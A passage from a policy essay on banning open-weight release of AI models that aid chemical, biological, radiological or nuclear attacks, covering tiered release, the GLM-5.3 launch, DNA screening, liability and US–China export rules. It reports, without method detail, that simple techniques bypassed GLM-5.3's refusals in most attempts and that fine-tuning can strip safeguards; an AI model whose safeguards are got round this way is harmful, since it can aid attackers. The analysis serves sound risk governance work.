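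The convention also shows why enforcement matters. It has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining. Publishing weights is visible, so a ban on release would be easier to enforce in that respect. But inspectors would need access to the model before release to determine whether it provides the uplift that makes release unlawful.

#### The H5N1 papers

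In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread between ferrets through the air. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out details that would let others repeat the work. The board changed its advice in March 2012, after considering revised papers and new information. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper, and voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's main findings. Both papers were out by the end of June.

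The board had weighed the danger against the benefits for public health, including better monitoring of bird flu. It also had new evidence that the viruses were less deadly in ferrets than many people had feared. A categorical ban based on the first reports could have taken the new evidence into account only if it changed whether the papers met the ban's condition.

Supporters of a ban can draw a different lesson from the same dispute. The board reversed itself within about three months, and Michael Osterholm, a member who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that officials had arranged the March meeting to produce that result. Nobody is known to have used the papers in an attack, but this is weak evidence that publishing them was right, since even a reckless decision that risks a rare disaster usually doesn't cause one.

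The dispute is also relevant to the fourth premise. Officials had hoped to give the full details only to scientists and health agencies that needed them, but found no practical way to do it. They had to either publish the details for everyone or withhold them even from people who could use them to protect the public. Controlling access to an AI model is technically easier, but legislators who used controlled access to justify a ban would need it working before the ban took effect.

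The US government has since focused more on controlling dangerous experiments. Its 2026 policy on gain-of-function research, meaning work that makes pathogens more dangerous, covers laboratory research based on computer designs. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* explains that the policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including the development of AI models, unless it involves an entity of concern, such as a country of concern. A ban on releasing models would go further, because it would restrict a tool before anyone had planned an experiment with it.

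## Release rules short of a categorical ban

Most alternatives to a categorical ban take effect before publication, while the developer still controls the model. Tiers, staged releases, compulsory tests and early access for defenders do not restrict anyone who has already downloaded the weights. Training a model without dangerous knowledge gives some protection after release. Governments can also make developers pay for harm or make weapon materials harder to buy.

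### Tiered release

Özcan and colleagues want a model's openness to depend on how safe its developer can show it to be. Most models would remain free to download. If a frontier model crossed a set danger threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer would send the weights only to researchers whose credentials it had checked. This arrangement is based on UK Biobank, a collection of genetic and health data that scientists must apply to use and must keep secure. Other researchers could use a sandbox, an isolated system where they could experiment on the model without receiving its weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these forms of access.

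Vetted downloads become riskier as more laboratories qualify. If each approved laboratory has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking its copy of the model in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 18 per cent with 20 laboratories and 87 per cent with 200. A leak of health data is also permanent, but unlike a leaked model, it doesn't give strangers a new ability.

A sandbox avoids this problem because the developer keeps the only copy and can end anyone's access. But researchers can do only what the sandbox permits, somebody has to pay for the computers and supervise their use, and a hospital whose records must stay on site gains nothing.

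The tiers also need boundaries, and developers have not agreed on any. Özcan and colleagues would have national AI safety institutes set them, because formal international standards take too long. To show how hard this could be, they compare two reports on AI and biology. The US National Academies looked mainly at specialised design tools and found that these could not produce a pandemic pathogen on their own. RAND looked mainly at language models and warned that they were fast approaching expert performance. Both thought that making a biological weapon still took considerable expertise, but the first report suggests continued monitoring and the second, acting sooner.

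One developer's caution may achieve little if others don't follow the same limits. In 2025 Anthropic warned that Opus 4 might carry high CBRN risk and kept its weights private, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure help with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but no common standard required DeepSeek to assess that risk.

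### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

The November 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues goes further towards saying where the boundaries should be. It asks developers to consider four dimensions together:

- **Deployment environment:** where people use the model, and under what rules and supervision.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm, from ordinary users with ready-made tools to groups with resources like a developer's.
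- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do for a misuser, especially where it removes the main obstacle to an attack.
- **Societal resilience:** how well society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

The environment, the threat and the capability determine how much danger a release creates, and resilience determines how much danger society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when its release would create more danger than society can absorb. A model too dangerous to release this year might therefore be acceptable later, for example once DNA manufacturers screen every order. Tse and colleagues call for a "holistic judgment" of the four dimensions and give no formula for combining them.

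#### Lower thresholds for open weights

Tse and colleagues set a lower capability threshold for open-weight models because a closed model's safeguards reduce its risk. Suppose a closed model could raise a misuser's chance of success by ten percentage points, but its refusals and monitoring block nine in ten attempts to get that help. On average, it raises the chance by one point. An open-weight model with its safeguards removed would match that average even if it could raise the chance by only one point. Misusers should also find the open-weight model easier to get, so its threshold may need to be lower still.

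The size of this adjustment depends on how well the closed model's safeguards work. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that people can sometimes override these safeguards by fine-tuning a model through its hosted service. If the safeguards in the example stopped only half of attempts, the closed model would add five points, and an open-weight model would need a full effect of five points to match it.

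#### Green, yellow and red zones

Developers use these thresholds to place a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is acceptable even after hostile modification, and the developer publishes the weights with documentation. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with extra measures, such as a staged release, access for vetted researchers, or hosted use while the developer decides whether to publish. In the red zone, the model has crossed a "red line", meaning an unacceptable outcome in a particular field, and the developer suspends the release until it has re-evaluated the model.

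The yellow zone is the hardest to apply to open weights. In the companion framework for AI models generally, it relies on checking customers' identities, filtering requests and answers, and controlling where people use the model. Developers can do none of this after publication, so the yellow zone for open weights mostly lists ways to share a model without publishing it yet, and gives little guidance on when a developer may move to full release.

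While a red-zone suspension lasts, it has the same effect as a ban, because nobody outside the developer gets the weights. But it can end after a re-evaluation, for example if the developer retrains the model or society becomes better prepared. Its trigger also differs from that of a ban on demonstrated uplift, so the rule could stop a model that no trial had proved dangerous and allow one with a small proven effect. The red lines cover biology and chemistry but apparently not radiological or nuclear weapons.

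The framework is also voluntary, and each developer decides which zone its model belongs in. Tse and colleagues expect that developers with different attitudes to risk will reach different conclusions about the same model. The framework therefore does not restrain a careless developer, though it is useful to a careful one. A regulator could make the zones binding, but would first have to replace the holistic judgment with limits that outside testers could check.

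### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. By their account, vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, then Z.ai offered it as a hosted service and later published the weights. Three of the framework's authors work at Z.ai, so the account is partly the company's description of its own conduct, but other sources confirm the main dates.

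| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and promises the weights in two weeks |
| 28 August | Z.ai publishes the weights |
| 17 September | CAISI publishes its assessment of the model's cyber capabilities |
| 29 September | Anthropic publishes its own tests |

The first two stages were close together. Z.ai gave selected partners access through a tiered programme, as Axios reported on 14 August, but subscribers to its coding service could already use the model when SiliconANGLE covered the launch. Z.ai announced test results the same day, so some testing must have come earlier. The weights have been on Hugging Face since 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

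#### What Z.ai tested

The tests Z.ai published were about software. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model solved 84.5 per cent of 1,507 tasks on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit flaws, it solved 130 of 869 tasks with six hours for each, up from 39 for GLM-5.2. All of the improvement came from later training. This supports the framework's advice to repeat safety tests whenever a developer changes how it trains a model, even if the base model stays the same.

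Z.ai also worked with two Chinese universities and several security companies to have the model look for unknown flaws. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that they confirmed 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. It describes more than 1,000 of these as medium to high risk, while Axios describes a similar number as high or critical. Either way, the work has lasting value if the software's makers fix the flaws.

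The GLM-5.3 model card lists no tests for biological or chemical misuse. It also lists no tests of what the model can do after hostile fine-tuning, which Tse and colleagues consider necessary before an open-weight release. The release therefore shows how a developer can organise the stages, but it doesn't show that anyone checked the model for CBRN uplift before publishing it. In Reflection's later tests, GLM-5.3 scored highest of 13 open models on chemistry relevant to weapons.

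#### What the delay achieved

Z.ai set the release date for the weights before it had finished testing, promising they would be available "in two weeks" (quoted in SemiAnalysis). It could still have postponed the release after a bad result, but only by breaking that public promise. A delay gives more protection if the release depends on a test result instead of a date.

The model's refusals were still weak afterwards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past them in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. The same techniques did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer. Stronger refusals would have deterred only casual misuse.

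The same team found GLM-5.3 almost as capable as Mythos Preview, the closed model that Anthropic had restricted in April. GLM-5.3 completed a full attack on ExploitBench in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public*. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the American frontier in cyber capability.

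Z.ai attached some legal conditions to the published weights. An organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review before offering the model to others as a service, according to the Chinese news report *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (IT之家, 2026). This could make the largest hosting companies more careful, but it does not cover smaller hosts or people who run the model themselves.

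### Compulsory tests and early access for defenders

A law could require every developer of a frontier model to test it before publishing the weights. Unless the law also set out what must happen after a bad result, the developer could publish the model anyway. The test would still be useful, because the results would give vaccine makers and police a warning and make it harder for the developer to claim later that it had not known about the danger.

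The law would also have to allow enough time for testing. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai published the model. For GLM-5.3, it published its assessment 20 days after the weights came out and 34 days after the announcement. If CAISI had received each model on the day Z.ai announced it, a five-week delay would probably have been enough for both assessments. Biological testing needs longer, since the laboratory trial of novices described earlier ran for eight weeks, not counting recruitment and analysis. A regulator could use quick knowledge tests to decide which models need a full trial, but those tests can miss dangerous models or flag safe ones.

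Early access lets defenders use this time. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders who got Mythos Preview through Anthropic's Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 less than five months later, so their head start over people with open weights was short. Any resulting repairs still protect the users who installed them.

For biology, early access might go to vaccine developers, public health laboratories and DNA synthesis companies, which could look for weaknesses that the model reveals. Because many of the remedies would take years, the rule should end early access only when a particular defence is in place. If no such defence is likely within a few years, the early-access period becomes an indefinite restriction, and the developer should say so.

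### Publishing a version without the dangerous knowledge

A developer could publish a version of its model trained without the dangerous knowledge and offer approved virologists the full version through a hosted service. The filtering experiments described earlier suggest that leaving out that knowledge would still hinder misuse after publication.

The developer has to plan for data filtering early. If tests find uplift in a finished model, the developer has to pay to train a new one from the start on filtered data. Removable modules would avoid this cost if they worked at frontier scale.

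Users can supply the missing information, so testers should examine the filtered version separately, with internet access. A rule that accepted filtering as proof of safety would reward developers for following a procedure whether or not it worked.

### Making developers liable

Liability leaves the release decision to the developer but makes it pay if someone uses the model to cause harm. It can also discourage a developer from avoiding tests. Under strict liability, the developer pays whether or not it knew of the danger, so it gains nothing by not knowing. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it was careless, and a bad test result could become evidence against it. It might therefore still prefer not to test, unless courts treated the failure to test as careless in itself.

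A developer cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the developer is worth. Suppose publishing a model would earn its developer $50 million and has a one in 1,000 chance of contributing to an attack that causes $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, 20 times the profit. But a developer worth $10 billion can lose at most that amount, so its own expected cost is only $10 million and it still has a reason to publish. The expected cost is even lower for a company that is nearly bankrupt.

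Compulsory insurance would discourage dangerous releases, because insurers would charge more to cover them. American law already requires nuclear power companies to carry insurance and to share the cost of a major accident up to a limit. But insurers would have little data for estimating how likely an attack is, and they may be willing to cover a laboratory accident but not a pandemic.

Victims would also have to prove that the model contributed to the attack, which is hard when the attacker ran it privately. Tse and colleagues note that responsibility is still unsettled when someone alters an open-weight model and causes harm. The person who removed the safeguards may have no money, and the original developer may argue that it did not make the dangerous version. Liability seems better suited to faults that harm ordinary users, who can find the supplier and show what went wrong, than to a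 rare attack with many victims.

### Controlling the physical route

Some critics of model restrictions would rather control the materials for weapons. Many routes to a biological weapon involve ordering synthetic DNA. A manufacturer can compare each order with the genetic sequences of known dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to order. This can stop an attacker whichever model they used, including one already public, without restricting anyone else's use of AI.

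Whether screening works better than withholding a model depends on what attackers could use instead. In the earlier comparison of baselines, attackers succeeded in 3 per cent of attempts with the new model and 1 per cent with the internet alone. If withholding the model brought the rate down to 1 per cent, screening would have to stop two-thirds of attempts to do as well. But if attackers could succeed 2.8 per cent of the time with an existing open model, withholding the new one would prevent very little, and screening would do better by stopping more than about 7 per cent of attempts.

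#### The state of the rules

The largest DNA synthesis companies have screened orders voluntarily for years. In 2024 the US government issued a framework that required federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. At the end of 2025, no federal law required every company selling DNA in the United States to screen its orders. Britain had voluntary guidance. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening that December as part of a biotechnology law that the European Parliament and member states would have to approve.

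#### The gaps

Voluntary screening fails if an attacker can find a company that screens badly or not at all. In a test reported in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. The researchers did not assemble the virus, so the test shows that screening failed, not how easily someone could make a weapon.

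AI may also make dangerous sequences harder to recognise. In 2025 researchers at Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign toxins in ways that commercial screening software often missed. After its makers improved it, the software still missed about 3 per cent of the redesigned toxins most likely to work. Screening software therefore needs regular updates, and its makers may need early access to new models to prepare those updates.

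Governments could close some of these gaps by making screening compulsory and testing companies without warning. They would also have to deal with machines that let laboratories make DNA themselves, and with companies in countries that do not require screening. Even perfect screening would not stop someone who obtained a pathogen another way, or who wanted a chemical or radiological weapon. Preventing chemical and radiological attacks depends on other controls, such as limits on the sale of certain chemicals and the licensing of radioactive sources.

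Screening is worth requiring regardless of what governments decide about open weights. How far it can replace restrictions on models depends on how many attackers it would stop, which nobody has measured.

### The rules applied to three models

Suppose three developers each want to publish a model, and researchers have tested all three after altering them as a capable misuser might. The law defines uplift as an increase of at least five percentage points in people's chance of success. For the first model, the trial rules out an increase that large. For the second, it finds an increase of two points, with a plausible range from −5 to +9. For the third, it finds an increase of 12 points, with a plausible range from 6 to 18. The table shows the probable result of each rule if it were the only one in force, with a ban on demonstrated uplift for comparison.

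| Rule | No uplift | Disputed uplift | Clear uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical ban | Publish | Publish | Never publish |
| Tiered release | Publish | Vetted downloads or a sandbox | Sandbox or no outside access |
| Concordia AI and Z.ai zones | Green: publish | Probably yellow: restrict or stage | Probably red: suspend and re-evaluate |
| Staged release with a fixed date | Publish after a short delay | Publish after a short delay | Publish after a short delay, unless the developer reconsiders |
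| Compulsory testing, no duty to pass | Publish | Publish with a warning | Publish with a stronger warning |
| Early access for defenders | Publish, since waiting gains little | Publish after defenders have had time | Publish when a defence is ready, which may take years |
| Version without dangerous knowledge | Publish the full model | Publish a filtered version | Publish a filtered version if it passes its own test |
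| Strict liability | Publish | Depends on the developer's wealth and insurance | A rich developer may hold back; a poor one may publish |
| DNA screening | Publish | Publish; screening stops some biological attacks | Publish; screening stops some biological attacks |

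## Whether a national ban works when other countries publish

A national ban binds only the developers its government can reach, but anyone in the world can download published weights. The ban therefore keeps a capability out of public hands only if nobody in another country publishes an equivalent model. People who oppose a ban for this reason may mean that an equivalent is already public, that one soon will be, or that one might be someday. Each claim needs different evidence and weakens the case for a ban by a different amount.

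### What a foreign release takes away from a ban

Banning a model's release prevents very little harm if another public model is already as good at the dangerous task. A foreign model that matches an American one at building web pages may be much worse at virology. In Reflection's test of laboratory work with human pathogens, the American model Beam and the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored almost the same. If that test measured what matters to an attacker, neither government could have removed the capability by banning its own country's model.

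If a foreign equivalent is only months away, a ban delays the added risk, and even a short delay can be valuable. Suppose publishing a model raises the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack by 0.2 percentage points, and a foreign developer will publish an equivalent in six months. The ban then avoids a one-off risk of 0.1 points, or 1,000 expected deaths if the attack would kill a million people. A standing ban can do more. If the yearly risk from the best public models grows by 0.2 points each year, keeping those models six months behind where they would otherwise be lowers the risk by 0.1 points in every year the ban lasts. It also gives governments six more months to prepare for each new level of capability.

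These gains depend on the banning country being ahead. A ban delays nothing if foreign developers already publish the strongest open models. In late 2026 most of those models come from China, so a Chinese ban would have a larger immediate effect than an American one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stronger models but already keep their best weights private. An American ban would therefore matter mainly if one of them later decided to release those weights, or if a smaller American developer made a large advance.

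The claim that a foreign developer might publish an equivalent someday is the weakest of the three, because people can say it about almost any restriction. It needs an estimate of how likely that is. In the earlier worked example, waiting to test a model stopped being worthwhile once the chance that someone else would cause the same harm passed 42 per cent. The estimate also has to account for the ban's own effect, since foreign developers might copy the rule or hurry to win the customers it leaves unserved.

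Some evidence of the second reaction comes from June 2026, when the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's latest models. A Lawfare article reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as a model without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and a Japanese company promoted its own model as free from the risk of export controls. The article describes the timing as deliberate. But Z.ai cannot have trained GLM-5.2 overnight, so the order probably affected the marketing of models more than their supply. Customers quickly found an alternative, but it was still months behind the best closed models.

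Just Security argues that export controls may gain time but are unlikely to succeed when developers worldwide share and adapt open weights. It judges success by which country leads in AI. Gaining time could be enough to justify a rule about biological weapons, provided governments use that time.

### Why China supports open weights

The Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, infers that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Chinese officials also have strong reasons to want such models published.

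Several of these reasons come from a shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). Once a company publishes its weights, developers abroad can improve the model at their own expense, and customers can run it on their own chips. Chinese chipmakers can also tune their hardware to the model, which helps them compete with Nvidia.

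Open weights help Chinese companies win foreign customers who would not trust a Chinese-hosted service. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said that American customers "just don't accept your API", the interface for using models on the company's servers. Other companies need openness less. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba, which has a large cloud business, kept its strongest Qwen 3.6 model closed but published weights again with Qwen 3.8. Chinese companies might therefore stop publishing their best models for commercial reasons, without any order from Beijing.

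The Chinese government also uses the models in its diplomacy. In July, 29 countries became founding members of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, which promises developing countries access to AI. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor cited by Cheung and Wang, argues that countries which adopt Chinese models will naturally accept the technical standards that come with them. Another Lawfare article compares this with China's earlier sales of telecoms equipment. Ethiopia came to depend on one Chinese supplier and recovered some bargaining power only years later, through a second Chinese supplier.

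Chinese officials want banks, ministries and the army to be able to run models offline on secret data, with no foreign company able to cut them off. This is a reason for those bodies to hold the weights, but they could do so under a private licence, so it is a weaker reason to release the weights publicly.

Hardly any of these aims requires a model that can help someone make a weapon. If developers could leave out dangerous biological knowledge, their models would serve chipmakers, foreign customers and Chinese diplomats almost as well. Beijing could therefore accept a narrow ban and keep most of what it wants from open weights.

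#### What might change Beijing's mind

Webster doubts that Chinese officials fear dissidents using open models, because the state already watches the Chinese internet closely. He thinks a serious cyberattack on China, or a demonstration that AI had helped someone create a dangerous biological or chemical agent, could change the policy. A disaster traced to a Chinese model would also damage the country's reputation, and he recalls the accusations China faced over Covid-19. Even then, officials might require developers to filter their training data or strengthen refusals before they forbade publication.

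Chinese experts told Webster that because American companies are ahead, they would probably encounter any extraordinary danger first, which would give Beijing time to block the next Chinese release. This plan is sensible for dangers that show up quickly and that American companies disclose. It would not help with an ability that people discover only after a Chinese developer has published the weights.

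An engineer at Z.ai gave Cheung and Wang another reason not to worry. Most people lack the computing power to run the largest models on a scale that would threaten China, the engineer said, and the United States, which has it, already has better models. This may be true of large cyber campaigns, but it is less reassuring about biological attacks, because a small group planning one could rent enough hardware to ask a model for advice.

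### Talks and proposals for limits

Chinese officials were discussing limits before Moonshot released Kimi K3. In early July, Reuters reported that the authorities had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The options went as far as barring public release, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). About a week later, in a speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and for early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI secure.

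Chinese legal scholars have proposed a compromise called "tiered governance". At a discussion organised in May by a court within the Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three levels of control. Developers of basic open-source technology would file details with a regulator. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls. Core technology that affects national security would normally stay closed. Cheung and Wang think the idea is gaining support, and note that an account run by the state broadcaster was explaining it to the public by late July.

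The scholar Huang Li has made the proposal closest to the ban considered here, a "negative list" that would forbid publishing the weights of any model that people could use to work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons. As Cheung and Wang describe it, this condition is broader than demonstrated uplift because it covers any model that could be used this way, even if no one has measured an improvement over the internet. The proposal is academic and has no legal force.

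China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and revised in 2025, also warns that AI could make it easier for non-experts to obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The 2024 version advises developers to exclude sensitive data about such weapons from training. But the framework is guidance and does not forbid anyone from publishing a model that fails a test. In July 2025 Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework with red lines for biological and chemical risks, but it is also voluntary.

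### The draft export catalogue

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The official announcement, reprinted in 新华网's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026), lists 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The proposal would ban companies from exporting 14 of the 40 and require a licence for the other 26.

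The announcement's thresholds are in a technical annex, which Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) quotes in part. A large model would need a licence if it met any one of three conditions: its developer used at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train it, it had at least two trillion parameters, or it ranked in the world's top ten on mainstream public tests at the time of export. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also reports the two-trillion figure.

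Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8-Max and Baidu's closed model ERNIE 5.0 all have more than two trillion parameters, according to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026). DeepSeek V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The weights of the Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek models are already public, so the controls would not apply to those versions, but they could apply to future releases. The table shows how a company could supply a restricted model abroad under the draft. It is based mainly on the commerce ministry's answers in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (央视新闻, 2026).

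| Way of supplying the model | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Hosted access through an app, website or programming interface | Outside the controls |
| Weights already published | Outside the controls |
| New open-source release | Automatic licence |
| Installation on the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Other local installation abroad | Licence needed |
| Transfer of ownership to a foreign company | Licence needed |

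The ministry says that companies can export under an automatic licence almost as soon as they report the export. The ministries would also prohibit exporting models that are trained on "core data", China's most sensitive legal category of data, and then offered as a service.

The ministries took comments until 15 November. When Token Runner checked on 28 October, they had published no final catalogue, so only a temporary duty to register exports was in force. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered the open release of several of its models. At least one open-weight developer had therefore gone through the new procedure without being stopped.

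#### Security, advantage and weapons

The draft would do little to keep a dangerous model from attackers, because a developer who wanted to publish the weights would automatically get a licence. A foreign customer who wanted a private copy of a restricted model would have to wait for one. The draft makes more sense as a way to stop foreign rivals from buying valuable technology or the companies that own it.

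Recent events support that reading. 荣 traces the policy partly to Manus, a Chinese AI company that moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. China blocked the sale in April 2026. In Global Times's *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), Cui Fan, a Chinese trade professor, said that updating the catalogue helps keep China's most advanced technologies from being "cherry-picked" by foreigners. The list also includes methods for making solar panels, an industry that Chinese companies dominate.

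The plan is also partly about security. The commerce ministry's main example is AI that writes and modifies malicious software, which it fears terrorists and other non-state groups could use against critical infrastructure. The ministries would also ban exports of certain techniques for genetically modifying pathogens, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). But that item covers laboratory know-how, and the ministry does not connect it with AI. Its explanation does not make open release depend on whether a model helps people make weapons.

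The size limit can't replace such a condition, because GLM-5.3 is far below the limit yet scored higher than Kimi K3 on Reflection's test of weapons-relevant chemistry. GLM-5.3 might still need a licence because of its ranking or the computing power behind it, but those criteria don't measure weapons risk either.

The draft's most useful feature for preventing weapons may be its requirement that developers apply for a licence before an open release. Even if the licence is automatic, officials hear about the model while they can still stop the release. They could later make the licence depend on a biological test without building a new system.

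### Whether rivals could agree

A contagious weapon would endanger people in both China and the United States, no matter which country's model helped make it. Amodei's hope that China would accept mandatory testing rests on this shared danger. An agreement limited to publication would also restrict countries less than most arms control agreements do. Each country could keep building its strongest models and using them at home, as long as its developers did not publish the weights.

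The nuclear powers accepted a similar bargain in 1968. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to pass nuclear weapons to other countries, but kept their own. Although they were rivals, each preferred a world with fewer nuclear states. The treaty has not stopped all proliferation. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and later tested a bomb.

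So far the two governments have agreed to much less on AI. They have said that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, the month of the Trump–Xi summit, they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The Reuters report published by AsiaOne mentions no commitment on biological weapons or on publishing weights. The channel could still help if, for example, one government found a dangerous ability in a model that a company in the other country was about to publish.

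#### Why a country might break its promise

A shared interest may not be enough to make both countries keep an agreement, because the country that publishes gains customers and influence while every country bears the danger. Suppose a release is worth 10 to a country that publishes alone and 5 to each country if both publish equivalent models. Suppose also that the first release causes the same expected harm to both countries and a second adds none. The table shows the result for two levels of harm.

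| What the countries do | Harm of 8 to each | Harm of 12 to each |
|---|---|---|
| Neither publishes | 0 each | 0 each |
| Only one publishes | 2 for the publisher, −8 for the other | −2 for the publisher, −12 for the other |
| Both publish | −3 each | −7 each |

With a harm of 8, each country does better by publishing regardless of what the other does, so both publish and end up at −3. Both would have preferred the 0 they would get if neither published, but an agreement to hold back would need penalties to work. With a harm of 12, a country that publishes alone does worse than if it had held back, so it will hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. If it expects the other to publish, it will publish too, since −7 is better than −12.

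For a model that seriously helped amateurs make contagious weapons, the second column seems more realistic, because a pandemic would cost any country far more than it could earn from a popular model. An agreement would then depend mostly on reassuring each country that the others would comply. But each government acts on its own estimate of the harm, and an official who believes chatbots add little to what terrorists can already do will find the first column more realistic.

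#### Checking compliance

Governments would easily notice a breach, since a developer cannot publish weights in secret. A state could pretend that a deliberate release was a leak, but other governments would still know that the weights were public.

Agreeing beforehand on which models are too dangerous to publish would be much harder. No company wants a rival government's inspectors to hold its unreleased weights, and evidence detailed enough to prove uplift might help an attacker. Testing through a hosted service keeps the weights with the company, but it restricts what testers can do, as British and American officials found with Kimi K3. Testers also can't normally alter a hosted model as freely as a misuser could after release. The Wire China warns that without reliable measurements, officials will misjudge some models, and any dangerous one they approve will spread worldwide.

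Retaliation also works poorly when a breach cannot be undone. If a country breaks a trade agreement, its partner can raise tariffs until the country complies. Sanctions on a country that let a developer publish a dangerous model might deter the next release, but the weights would stay public. Sceptics can add that the Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention for years, although it did so in secret.

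#### Acting without an agreement

The United States can also try to slow foreign developers without their consent. Amodei argues that keeping advanced chips from China would make it harder to train dangerous models that American law cannot reach. This could lengthen the delay that an American ban creates. But the chip shortage is one reason Chinese companies publish their weights, so tighter controls might leave these companies with weaker models and more reason to release them. Tighter controls could also make Beijing less willing to cooperate on anything else.

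An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the strongest open models of 2026, but not those of Mistral, which is French. As training gets cheaper, developers in more countries will be able to build models at any given level of danger. The two governments would have to bring those countries into the agreement before their companies could build such models, because a single release outside it would make the capability public.

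## What the law lets governments stop

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a law that forbids publishing a model's weights because the model gives CBRN uplift. Officials in both could use other powers against such a release, but those powers are much stronger before publication than after. China's draft export rules would make developers apply for a licence before publishing, which developers would get automatically.

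| Law or policy | Before the weights are public | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No approval needed, but the Commission may be able to step in | The Commission can demand withdrawal or recall, and fine the developer |
| US export controls | The government could demand a licence | Published weights are generally exempt |
| White House accord | Voluntary audits | No power over copies |
| California's SB 53 | The developer must publish a report | Fines for breaking the reporting rules |
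| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties from January 2027 | Similar fines |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and puts extra duties on any that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that it will.

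The threshold could miss some capable open models. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per active parameter for each word fragment, so a model with 40 billion active parameters, like GLM-5.3, would stay under the limit if its developer trained it on fewer than about 42 trillion fragments. The Commission can still designate a model below the limit, but it would have to notice the model first. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* lists the factors it considers, including the model's autonomy, its number of users and the tools it can operate.

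Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) requires developers of systemic-risk models to test them, including by simulating attacks, and to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". Developers must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties don't forbid release outright. But if a model gave amateurs serious help with a contagious weapon, and no safeguard would still work after its weights were published, keeping them private might be the only adequate way to mitigate the risk. The duty would then work like a ban, though no court has yet interpreted it that way.

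The AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from some paperwork, such as technical documentation for regulators, unless the model poses systemic risk. The exemption also requires a free and open-source licence, and GLM-5.3 might not qualify because its licence puts conditions on the largest hosting companies.

#### The Code of Practice

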